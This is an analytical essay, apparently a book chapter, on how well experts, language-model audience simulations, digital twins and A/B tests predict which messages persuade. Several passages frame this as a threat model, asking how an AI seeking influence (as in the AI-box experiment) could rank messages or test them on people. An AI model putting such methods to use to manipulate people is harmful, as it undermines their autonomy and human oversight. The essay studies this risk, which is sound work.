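Suppose, using invented numbers, that stories beat statistics by 0.10 on average, and that this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.12 from one use to the next. With enough studies, a researcher can be almost certain that stories are better on average, but they will still do worse about one time in five. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that the effects stayed small and inconsistent even when researchers restricted the rule to particular conditions, such as certain topics or audiences.

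The review compares one form of message with another, so it doesn't show that persuasion fails. Two messages can both work well and hardly differ in effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, for example, describes an experiment with four kinds of persuasive AI, all of which changed people's attitudes. Neither tailoring the message to the reader nor letting the reader discuss it with the AI added much to the effect of a single generic message. Anyone who had reasoned that a tailored argument must be far more persuasive would have been wrong, at least in that experiment.

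### Forecasts in which experts did better

Experts sometimes forecast better than the public. Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to forecast the results of an experiment on 4,931 Republicans and Democrats. The experiment compared seven messages encouraging mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic with a baseline. Forecasters predicted how each message would change attitudes and intentions, and how many people would sign a pledge or share it. Those who forecast accurately earned tickets in a raffle for $50 gift cards.

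The academics and practitioners made smaller errors than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. The experiment had found no evidence that any of the seven messages worked. When no message works, the forecaster who predicts the smallest effects is the most accurate, even with no idea which message is best. This may explain most of the experts' advantage. Each forecaster predicted 56 effects of the messages, and the average predictions had almost no correlation with the results (−0.03).

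The same forecasters were much better at predicting what people thought to begin with. Their average predictions of attitudes, intentions and pledges in the baseline groups correlated at 0.82 with the actual values, although this rests on only eight comparisons. Knowing an audience's opinions seems to be a different skill from knowing how a message will change them.

Forecasters also underestimate persuasion. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked people how 60 news articles about climate change would affect readers who doubted it. People who supported climate action expected no change, and fellow sceptics expected the articles to backfire. In an experiment with 1,000 sceptics, reading one of the articles raised their concern about the climate by over 0.2 standard deviations. It didn't change their donations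 or, on the whole, their support for climate policies. Tohidi and colleagues found no evidence for their hypothesis that sceptics would best predict how other sceptics would react.

### Why experience may fail to teach

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered a general explanation for failures like these in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, whose quick judgements were often excellent, and Kahneman had studied confident experts who were often wrong. They largely agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the same signs keep preceding the same outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

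Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, had drawn a similar distinction in *Educating Intuition* (2001). He called an environment kind if accurate feedback helps people learn the right lessons, and wicked if the feedback misleads them. His example of a wicked environment was the practice of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting people. A fundraiser who sends a favourite appeal to the most generous donors may similarly mistake their generosity for proof that the appeal was well chosen.

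The street con comes close to meeting the conditions, because the swindler gets a quick, clear result each time and strangers react to the trick in similar ways. The swindler learns only about people who stop to watch, but those are the only people he or she needs to fool.

A sales call is less regular. The salesperson hears a hesitation at once and often learns quickly whether the customer has bought. But the price and the customer's budget also affect the sale, and a salesperson who gets the best leads will look skilful. Someone who makes thirty calls a day can probably still learn how to answer common objections, but it's harder to learn which customers would have bought anyway.

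An election campaign meets hardly any of the conditions. The result comes after months of work, and a campaign can win in spite of its message. Suppose a good message adds one percentage point to a candidate's vote share, and other factors make results vary between races with a standard deviation of ten points. A consultant would have to follow about 1,600 races with such a message and 1,600 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and most of the issues would have changed by then.

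A test result may stop holding within two weeks. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a paper on the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a message that increased people's intentions to follow health advice in one test but had no significant effect about two weeks later, under nearly identical conditions. The first result may have been luck, or people's views of the pandemic may have settled in the meantime.

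The same job can also give good feedback on one skill and poor feedback on another. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman points out that psychotherapists see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, so they can learn which words calm anger or build trust. They rarely find out how the patient is doing years later, so they have little chance to learn which treatments suit which patients. Persuaders seem to be in much the same position. A con man's inside man could become very good at handling the mark in front of him, but a consultant gets little useful feedback on which slogan will persuade a million strangers.

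The practitioners' poor forecasts show that ordinary campaign experience doesn't teach people to rank messages. But the forecasts are weaker evidence for Kelly's view than they look, because most of the practitioners had never learned the measured effect of anything they wrote. A forecaster that had studied the results of thousands of experiments might do better.

### How a language model stands in for an audience

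Language models are trained on reports of many such experiments, along with much else that people have written about themselves. The usual way to get a forecast from one is to simulate an audience. Suppose a campaign wants to know whether the message about the Gallup poll increases support for legal cannabis. The campaign describes a person to the model, say a 58-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who didn't go to college, and tells the model to answer as she would. It writes one prompt with the message and one without, and ends both with the same question, such as how strongly she supports legalisation from 0 to 100.

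The campaign repeats this for several hundred simulated people, whose mix of ages, incomes and politics matches the country's. If the answers average 61 without the message and 65 with it, the simulated persuasive effect is 4 points. To check the simulation, the campaign needs an experiment on real people. If their averages are 61 and 63, the simulation predicted the right direction but twice the actual effect.

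*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compared effects simulated with GPT-4 to 476 real effects from 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. It also did well on studies that came out after its training data ended, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

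In 2026 *Nature* published a larger version of this work. In a commentary, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining the model's predictions with people's forecasts worked better than using either alone. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could help pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccines, which a model might do even if it refuses to write such posts.

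GPT-4 is several generations old. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is a more recent test in which models read the plans of economics experiments and forecast the effects directly, without impersonating anyone. The experiments' results appeared only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The model's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Where Vivalt could remove the part of the error caused by noise in the experiments themselves, the figures were about 0.015 and 0.038.

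This is the best evidence so far that a very capable reader can do without some experiments. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that turned out to be harder to predict, so a user would know which forecasts to trust least. But the experiments covered economic interventions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about persuasion. An error of 0.053 standard deviations may also be too big to choose between messages. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, that error is 1.6 points, and two competing messages may well differ by less.

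### Why a high correlation may not help to choose a message

The model's correlation of 0.85 could come almost entirely from distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones, so it doesn't show that the model can nearly always pick the better of two messages. Some experiments are about obscure subjects on which people change their minds easily. Others are about abortion or gun control, where a paragraph of text has very little effect. A forecaster who knows this will get a high correlation across studies, even if they can't say which of two paragraphs about gun control works better.

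In an extreme case, a forecaster knows the average effect in every study exactly but gives all the messages within a study the same forecast, and so cannot rank messages on the same subject. If the study averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the messages within each study have a standard deviation of 3.1 points around their average, the forecasts will still have a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. If the standard deviation within each study is only 1 point, the correlation rises to 0.98.

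GPT-4 was probably not this extreme. The same research team also looked at megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, and found correlations that were lower but comparable to those of experts. But someone who wants to persuade people usually already knows the subject and the audience, and has to choose between several reasonable drafts. The correlation across different studies gives little information about that choice.

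Tests of web pages come closer to this choice. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) used 330 A/B tests from commercial websites. The model Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions of a page and predicted which one had won. Always choosing the new version would have been right 76% of the time, so Dooskin scored the predictions using kappa, which is 0 for a forecaster who does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The model scored 0.14. On the tests with a statistically significant winner it scored 0.11, which could have been luck.

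Dooskin also asked 15 human experts. They agreed with each other quite often (a kappa of 0.53), but their predictions scored about zero against the results. They seem to have shared beliefs about what makes a good page, and those beliefs didn't predict what visitors did. The model probably absorbed similar beliefs from its training data. Dooskin found that models with different instructions agreed with each other far more than with the results. Asking one model many times and taking a vote is therefore a poor check, because the votes mostly repeat one opinion.

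The model did better when it was allowed to skip tests it was unsure about. It then answered about half of all the tests and scored 0.31 on those with a significant winner. Dooskin followed this up by checking only the model's unanimous predictions on tests it had not seen. Of these 33 predictions, 25 were right, but always choosing the new version would have been right 31 times. The sample was too small to be conclusive.

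Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of this kind, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the failures. A bigger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better than the cheap one. Later models may do better, and a screenshot of a shop's web page gives a model less to reason about than a political argument does. Still, the test measured the skill an advertiser would want, and the model showed very little of it.

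### Copies of particular people

Someone trying to persuade one person, like the AI in Yudkowsky's box experiment, needs to predict how that person will respond rather than the average response. Several companies sell digital twins, which are language models that imitate a particular individual using information about them.

The most favourable results come from twins based on long interviews and surveys. According to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the effects these twins predicted in five social science experiments correlated at 0.92 with the real effects, but were too large. With only five experiments, even a true correlation of about 0.2 would be compatible with that result. The correlation is again between effects on groups, so it doesn't show that each twin behaved like the person it was based on.

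Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how closely digital twins match the individuals they represent. They built twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, then gave the same people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

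They also measured how close the answers were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. A model given only 14 facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, so the other 500 or so answers barely improved accuracy on this measure. Those answers did help somewhat in telling people apart, since the correlation with demographic facts alone was lower, at 0.145. The twins estimated the group's average answer about as accurately as asking ten real people would.

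A twin whose answers resemble a person's own may still predict poorly how persuasion would change them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which had measured how 11 interventions changed people's beliefs about the climate, their support for policies and their actions. Three language models answered on behalf of each participant. Their answers were about as close to the real ones as those of simple statistical formulas fitted to human data, but their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by around 9 points, compared with around 4 for the formulas.

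Li and Ji then tried to improve the simulation as a user without experimental results would have to, by choosing the instructions that produced the most lifelike answers. The chosen instructions gave each model the answers of similar people, but they made the errors about effects worse in eight cases out of nine. For one model, the error about people's actions rose from 8 points to 44. Like the people who forecast the mask messages, the models could describe an audience fairly well but could not predict what would change it.

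The models were worst at predicting actions. In the real data, people's beliefs about the climate were only weakly related to what they did (a correlation of 0.11), but in the simulated data the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions. The models seem to have produced answers as if people who come to believe in a cause will act on it. An AI that relied on such predictions to direct people would overestimate how many would act. Li and Ji used small, cheap models that were already dated by 2026, so stronger ones may make a smaller error.

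Training on experimental data can improve simulated audiences. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers that 400,491 people gave in 210 past experiments. In studies that were new to it, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the pattern of people's answers. Given Li and Ji's results, this doesn't prove that the model predicts effects better. The improvement also depended on trials that other people had run, even though the model ran none of its own.

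### How often a simulated audience needs checking

Kelly's point about testing simulations also applies to simulated audiences. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify work out what such a test requires. They checked their theory on headline tests from the website Upworthy, where the model's raw answers gave an effect only 39% as large as the real one.

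Calibration closed this gap. It uses cases where both people and the model have answered to learn how to translate the model's answers into people's. But it works for a new message only under two conditions. First, the model's answer, together with what is known about the person, has to capture everything about the message that affects the person's behaviour. If a headline works because it names a singer who became famous after the model's training ended, the model's answer will miss this, and calibration can't recover it. Second, the translation has to be the same for the new message as for the old cases. It will be different if, for example, readers have grown tired of a style of headline they used to click on.

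A correction learned in one setting can make predictions worse in another. In the survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, so a user might learn to halve its estimates. But the estimates for Upworthy's headlines were already too small, and halving them would have reduced them to a fifth of the real effect.

None of this research gives a fixed interval for recalibration, and there probably isn't one. The translation needs a new check whenever something it depends on might have changed, such as the audience, the subject or the kind of behaviour that matters. If the COVID message really did stop working, that could mean a check every couple of weeks during a crisis. A soap manufacturer might go much longer between checks. Bickley also warns that companies alter or retire their models without notice, so a user may have to start again even when the audience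 is the same.

Each check of a simulated audience requires results from real people. If the simulation picks the better of two messages 65% of the time, a tester would need about 85 pairs of messages with winners already established by human trials to have a four-in-five chance of showing that this isn't luck. Persson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify a prediction about a truly new kind of message without human results, and that the assumptions are hardest to defend where a simulation would be most useful.

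Simulated audiences can still make trials more productive. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using them to choose which ideas to test on people, and warns that their rankings are coarser than they look. It adds that finding out how much coarser takes trial and error with human data. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes ways to combine a model's predictions with human answers to get more precise results, and to divide a budget between the two.

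Even a poor simulation can be valuable if an AI can run it on many drafts. Suppose its scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with how well messages on one subject really work. If the AI writes 1,000 messages and keeps the one with the highest score, that message will on average be 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical one. A persuader who tested two messages on people, with no error, and kept the better one would gain slightly less, an average of 0.56 standard deviations. But the AI's advantage depends on the correlation really being 0.2, and without results from people the AI couldn't tell whether it was 0.2 or zero.

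## How an online A/B test works and what it costs

People now usually test what persuades others with an online A/B test. It serves the same purpose as Hopkins's keyed coupons, but it is faster and assigns people to versions at random. If these tests cost almost nothing, a persuader who can't predict what will work can try everything. The cost depends mostly on how many people a test needs, which is often far more than a beginner would guess.

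### One test from start to finish

Suppose a news site invites its readers to sign up for a newsletter, and 1.0% of those who see the invitation click on it. An editor thinks different wording would get more clicks, so she writes a second invitation. The current invitation is version A, and the new one is version B.

When a reader arrives, the site's software randomly picks which version to display. It stores the choice so that the reader sees the same version on the next visit. Few readers know that they are in a test. Because the assignment is random, keen and bored readers are about equally common in both groups, so any difference in click rates must come from chance or the wording. But someone who reads the site on both a phone and a laptop may see both versions.

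The software records who clicked, and at the end the editor compares the two groups' click rates. Before she trusts them, she should check that the groups are the right size. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a test that was meant to split users evenly but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 500,000, so something had probably gone wrong with the assignment. Kohavi ran Microsoft's experiments at the time, and he and Thomke say mismatches like this turned up there about once a week.

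If version B has won, it replaces version A, and the editor writes another challenger.

### How many people a test needs

The smaller the difference a tester wants to detect, the more people it takes to tell it apart from chance. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as a click or a vote, the number needed is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1−p)/d²

Here n is the number of people who see each version, p is the average share who say yes, and d is the difference between the versions that the tester wants to detect. The term p(1−p) measures how much people's responses vary. It is largest when half of them say yes and small when almost nobody does. The 2 at the front is there because chance affects both of the groups being compared.

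The other two numbers determine how often the test goes wrong. A tester usually declares a winner only if the gap between the groups is at least 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a gap produced by chance. If the versions are equally good, this happens 5% of the time. Adding 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. The true difference therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022, *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*).

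If version B raises the newsletter's click rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, then p is 0.011 and d is 0.002, so the editor needs about 43,000 viewers per version. If a campaign compares two advertisements that would leave its candidate's vote share near 50% but half a percentage point apart, then p is 0.5 and d is 0.005, so the campaign needs about 157,000 people per version.

Since d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Going from 1.0% to 1.2% is a 20% improvement, which is very large for companies that have been testing for years. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that improvements are typically under 1%. To detect a 1% improvement in her click rate, from 1.0% to 1.01%, the editor would need more than 15 million readers per version.

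Tests that are too small can also mislead badly. A marketing journal published a test in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it on three other sites, each with 1.9 to 2.8 million users. Clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero. In a test with 919 visits, a small true improvement can pass the threshold only if chance makes it look many times larger.

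### Using what is already known about people

A tester needs fewer people if she has earlier measurements of them. Most of the variation in how people answer a question about voting comes from opinions they held before they watched the advertisement. If the tester asked them the question beforehand, she can compare each person's answer with the one predicted from their earlier answer, which removes much of that variation.

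If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the number of people needed falls to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, the campaign that needed 157,000 people per version would need about 30,000. The method helps the newsletter's editor much less, because a reader's past clicks are a poor predictor of whether he will click on this invitation. If the correlation is 0.2, she needs about 41,000 people instead of 43,000.

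The method also requires past data, which a new company lacks. Even with that data, it can be hard to implement correctly. Microsoft took about two years to do so, according to Dmitriev's mid-2010s talk *A/B Testing at Scale*.

A tester can also reduce the number of people needed by choosing an outcome that varies less or responds more strongly to the change being tested. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) reports that the right set of measures cut the number needed at ShareChat, a social media company, by a factor of 3.5. ShareChat could identify those measures because it had past tests to check them against.

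### Shifting visitors to the better version

In an ordinary A/B test, half the audience sees the worse version until the test ends. If version B of the invitation really is better, showing it to the 43,000 readers who saw version A would have produced about 86 more clicks. For a site that already has the readers, those lost clicks are much of what the site gives up by running the test.

A bandit algorithm reduces the loss by changing the split while the test is running. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must also find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. In one common method, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate a range of plausible click rates for each version. For each new reader, it picks a rate at random from each range and shows the version with the higher pick. The ranges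 overlap almost completely at first, so both versions get plenty of readers. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the algorithm rarely shows the worse version.

Bandit methods help more when there are many versions. An even split among ten would send 90% of readers to something other than the best one. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) recommends bandit methods for anyone who only wants to pick the best of many alternatives. They are less suitable for measuring how much worse the other versions were, because few people see those versions. They also need quick results. If donations take a week to arrive, the algorithm assigns people for that week without knowing which version is ahead.

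### Why repeated checking produces false winners

The 5% error rate holds only if the tester decides in advance how many people to include and judges the result once, at the end. An editor who can see live results will be tempted to check every day and stop as soon as version B is far enough ahead. This raises the error rate, because the gap between two equally good versions fluctuates as readers arrive, and each check is another chance to find it past the threshold. If she had waited, the lead would often have disappeared.

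*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking in a simulated survey. Imaginary voters chose between pairs of candidates at random, so a candidate's home region made no difference. A researcher who checked after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, would still have found in about 35% of the simulations that coming from the south mattered. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone willing to keep checking forever will always find a false winner eventually.

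Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. They estimate that stopping this way raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. The increase is smaller than the simulation might suggest, partly because many of the discoveries would have been false anyway.

Statisticians have largely solved this problem. Johari and colleagues devised a test that requires stronger evidence, so that the chance of a false winner stays below 5% however often the tester checks the results. A commercial testing service adopted it in January 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service Adobe later released that also allows continuous checking.

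These methods let a tester stop early when an effect is large. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* applied one to a survey that had asked 18,021 Europeans to choose between imaginary asylum seekers. The effect of an applicant's reason for migrating was clear after about 400 respondents, while the effect of coming from Syria was clear after about 5,800. But the stricter test misses some small effects. With all respondents included, it confirmed 20 of the 27 effects, compared with 24 for the ordinary test.

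### How often ideas succeed

A test can find a better version only if somebody has written one, and most ideas are no better. Kohavi and Thomke reported in 2017 that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested worked, a third made no clear difference and a third made things worse. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, only 10–20% of tests gave positive results. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give historical success rates of about 10% for Booking.com, Netflix and Google's advertising business, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Heavily tested products may have lower rates because earlier tests found the easy improvements.

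More recent figures are hard to compare with these. In *Squoosh Bench* (2026), which covers 318 past website tests, the new version won 137 times (43%), the original won 113 times, and 68 tests were inconclusive. But these tests were selected for an archive, and in the archive that Dooskin used, the new version had won 76% of the time. Selection can evidently change the success rate a great deal, so neither figure shows that designers' ideas have improved.

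When good ideas are rare, many of the apparent winners are false. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, and 100 of the new versions are real improvements while 900 make no difference. With the usual settings, the tests will detect about 80 of the real improvements. About 22 of the versions that make no difference will also appear to win, because chance pushes 2.5% of them past the threshold in the right direction. More than a fifth of the apparent winners are therefore false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 2,766 experiments on websites and found that about 70% of the effects were truly zero, and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

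Occasionally a neglected idea proves very valuable. Kohavi and Thomke describe how somebody at Bing suggested a different way of displaying the headlines of advertisements. Managers gave it a low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer noticed how little work it needed and tested it in 2012. Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an automatic alert meant to catch errors. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, which was more than any earlier idea had earned Bing. By contrast, Bing spent more than $25 million on showing content from Facebook and Twitter beside its search results, which barely affected revenue or use.

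Most progress comes in much smaller steps. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search over a year and a half raised the rate at which visitors booked by a total of 6%, according to figures that Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues cite. The average successful test added 0.3%, so if 8% of the tests succeeded, the 20 successes would add up to about 6%. But these gains came from making a service easier or more attractive to use, which didn't require anyone to change their opinion.

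### An archive of campaign advertisements

Political campaigns use similar tests to find out what changes people's votes. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that Swayable, an ad-testing company, ran in 2018 and 2020 for 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The experiments tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 respondents. Four of the paper's authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the academics on the team analysed the data independently. They also had the results of every experiment of this kind that the company had run, so the campaigns couldn't hide the failures.

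In each experiment, a campaign supplied several advertisements before deciding which to broadcast. Swayable recruited people online and assigned each of them to watch one of the advertisements or, in the comparison group, an unrelated public information video, such as one about texting while driving. It then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate on a scale from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a 0–100 scale.

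| Elections | People per advertisement | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, all offices | 479 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, offices below president | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With only a few hundred people per advertisement, luck makes some advertisements look much better or worse than they are. Hewitt and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation was due to chance and removed it. The last column shows the remaining spread, which is about half the average effect, so an advertisement that persuades 50% more people than average is not unusual. The absolute differences are tiny, and for the lower offices in 2020 the data were just about compatible with no difference between advertisements.

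The researchers then tried to find out what the better advertisements had in common. They collected theories from academic work and from Swayable's conversations with campaigners. These theories concerned whether attacks work better than praise, whether to make viewers angry or enthusiastic, whether the speaker should be a politician or an ordinary person, whether new facts help, and whether an advertisement can look too cheaply made or push too hard. Nineteen research assistants rated the advertisements on these features.

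Hardly any of the theories held up, and only one of 39 comparisons across elections gave a consistent and statistically significant result. Features that went with larger effects in 2018 didn't in the 2020 races for lower offices. In both groups of 2020 races, pushier advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, but they weren't consistently better at winning votes. Nobody assigned these features at random, so the comparisons can't show what caused an advertisement to work. But a campaign choosing an advertisement only needs to know which features go with success, and those features changed from one election to the next.

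This supports part of Kelly's argument. If the useful patterns change between elections, a campaign could not have learned which advertisement to run in 2020 by reading about 2018. Hewitt and colleagues say that features they didn't measure might predict persuasion better. A language model might detect such features, but the forecasting studies give little reason to expect that it could use them to rank advertisements for the same candidate.

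### Choosing an advertisement without being sure

A campaign needs 157,000 people per version to detect a difference of half a point, according to the formula. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at $2.50 per person, so a test of two advertisements would cost about $785,000. Campaigns don't need to run a test this expensive, which few could afford.

The formula is designed for somebody who wants to avoid claiming a difference that doesn't exist. But a campaign that has already made two advertisements has to run one of them anyway. It should choose the one with the better result so far, even if the evidence is weak, because the alternative is to guess. If the two are equally good, choosing either does no harm.

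Suppose one advertisement really is half a point better. The table shows how often tests of different sizes would identify the better one if each result is treated as a yes or no.

| People per version | Cost of the test | Better advertisement has the better result | Statistically significant result in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | 50% (a guess) | – |
| 2,000 | $10,000 | 62% | 5% |
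| 20,000 | $100,000 | 84% | 17% |
| 157,000 | $785,000 | 99.7% | 80% |

With 20,000 people per version, the campaign would choose the better version five times out of six, even though its result would be statistically significant only one time in six. Most of the practical benefit comes with far fewer people than the campaign would need to reach significance reliably.

The argument works only if switching to the apparent winner costs nothing. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) notes that for companies, a false discovery may be harmless in itself but becomes expensive if somebody has to build the new feature. A team that believes it has found a winner may also stop looking for a better one, and Berman and colleagues estimate that a website loses an average improvement of 1.95% this way for each false discovery. A campaign that chooses like this should not trust the size of the winner's result either,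 since the version that comes first has probably been lucky, and the campaign will have learned very little about what to make next time.

### How testing multiplies the value of money

Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to work out how much a campaign should spend on testing. They modelled a typical Senate race in which making an advertisement costs $15,000 and $200 of ordinary television advertising wins one vote. Each simulated campaign made several advertisements, tested them and spent the rest of its budget on the one with the best result, whether or not that result was statistically significant. For media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the campaign won the most votes by spending about 10–13% on testing. The best share would be zero if advertisements hardly differed, and 13–17% if they differed twice as much as the archive suggests.

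Testing helped rich campaigns far more than poor ones. Without testing, at $200 per vote, a campaign with $1 million would have won 5,000 votes and one with $5 million would have won 25,000. Testing gained the smaller campaign another 1,581 votes (32%) and the larger one another 15,197 (61%).

This happens partly because the richer campaign can try more advertisements. If both spend 12% of their budgets on testing, the smaller campaign has $120,000, enough to make five advertisements and test them on 18,000 people in total. The larger has $600,000, enough for twenty advertisements and 120,000 people. If advertisements vary in persuasiveness as much as those in the archive, the best of five would on average be 59% more persuasive than a typical one, and the best of twenty 95% more. Testing errors reduce both figures, but they reduce the richer campaign's less because it tests each advertisement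 on more people. The richer campaign can then afford to show its better advertisement to a much larger audience.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections. The direction of this result seems robust, since anyone who can show an advertisement to more people gains more from improving it. Their estimates of how many votes testing gains are less certain, because they assume that when advertisements have smaller effects on television than in a survey, the differences between them shrink in proportion. The researchers know of no study that has tested this assumption. The simulations also leave out the opponent's tests. If two equally rich campaigns both find better advertisements, much of the advantage presumably cancels out.

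### Who finds tests cheap and fast

Kohavi and Thomke write that companies can run online tests "at a negligible cost per incremental experiment", which is true for a company that already has the audience and the software. Each person can be in many tests at once, so the audience doesn't have to be divided among them. Bing was running over 200 tests at a time by 2013, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013). A few years later it was running 300–500, and Dmitriev calculated that with each user in at least 30 of them, there were over a billion possible versions of Bing.

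*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts agreed at a workshop on online A/B tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. One more test on such a platform takes a little of somebody's time and loses some results by showing some people a worse version. The platform has already paid for everything else, including the staff who work on its testing system. Microsoft had more than 80 people working on its system by 2017.

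A newcomer first has to buy or attract an audience. At $2.50 per person, the newsletter test would cost about $215,000 to detect an improvement of 0.2 percentage points in a click rate. Testing for an improvement in sales would probably cost more, because sales are a noisier outcome.

Buying online advertisements may be a cheaper way to reach people, but it isn't a proper A/B test. Google's advertising system shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will click on it, so two advertisements reach different kinds of people. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe a comparison that was supposed to be split evenly, but one design appeared 65,495 times and the other 83,331. This may not matter to a buyer who only wants clicks, but someone testing which message is more persuasive can't tell whether the message or the choice of viewers made the difference.

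How long a test takes also depends on the size of the audience. A site with a million readers a day could show its two invitations to 86,000 people in about two hours, though it would be wise to keep the test running long enough to check whether weekend readers behave differently. A site with 5,000 readers a day would need 17 days. Sigerson and colleagues give a typical range of three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. At two weeks per round, a tester gets no more rounds in a year than a crew running the big con did, but a large platform learns from thousands of tests in each round, while the crew learned from one mark.

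An AI system's opportunities to learn from tests therefore depend on who controls it. The company behind a popular chatbot is in the same position as Bing, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the methods they discuss may also apply to changes in a chatbot's model or instructions. An AI acting without such a company's help would be in the position of a newcomer. It could write a thousand versions of a message for almost nothing but would still have to find people to test them on.

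## What quick tests fail to measure

Large platforms can run thousands of tests a year partly because the tests measure things that happen within minutes. Someone who wants power needs results that take longer. If a group wants to stop a dam, a resident might click on its advertisement, decide that the dam is unsafe, sign a petition, give up an evening a week for a year, and eventually recruit and organise her neighbours. The later steps are worth more to the group but are harder to measure, because fewer people reach them and more things other than the group's message affect them. Counting clicks is a good way for the group to choose advertisements only if the ones that get the most clicks are also the best at bringing people to the later steps.

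### From clicks to money

Advertisers know most about the first gap, because they can sometimes find out what people bought after seeing an advertisement. In 2007 researchers at Yahoo did this with nearly 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer. They randomly chose 81% of the customers to see the retailer's advertisements when they logged in to Yahoo, and withheld them from the rest. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) reports that sales rose by about 5%. An estimated 93% of the effect came from the retailer's shops rather than its website, and 78% came from people who never clicked, so counting clicks would have missed most of it.

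Clicks can also make an advertisement look more effective than it is. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" will probably buy shoes on eBay whether or not an advertisement appears, so a click on one may not mean an extra sale. eBay's economists estimated that the company had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year. Lewis and colleagues still think clicks are useful for choosing between similar advertisements from one company, where more clicks may well mean more sales. That assumption gets weaker as the advertisements become less alike.

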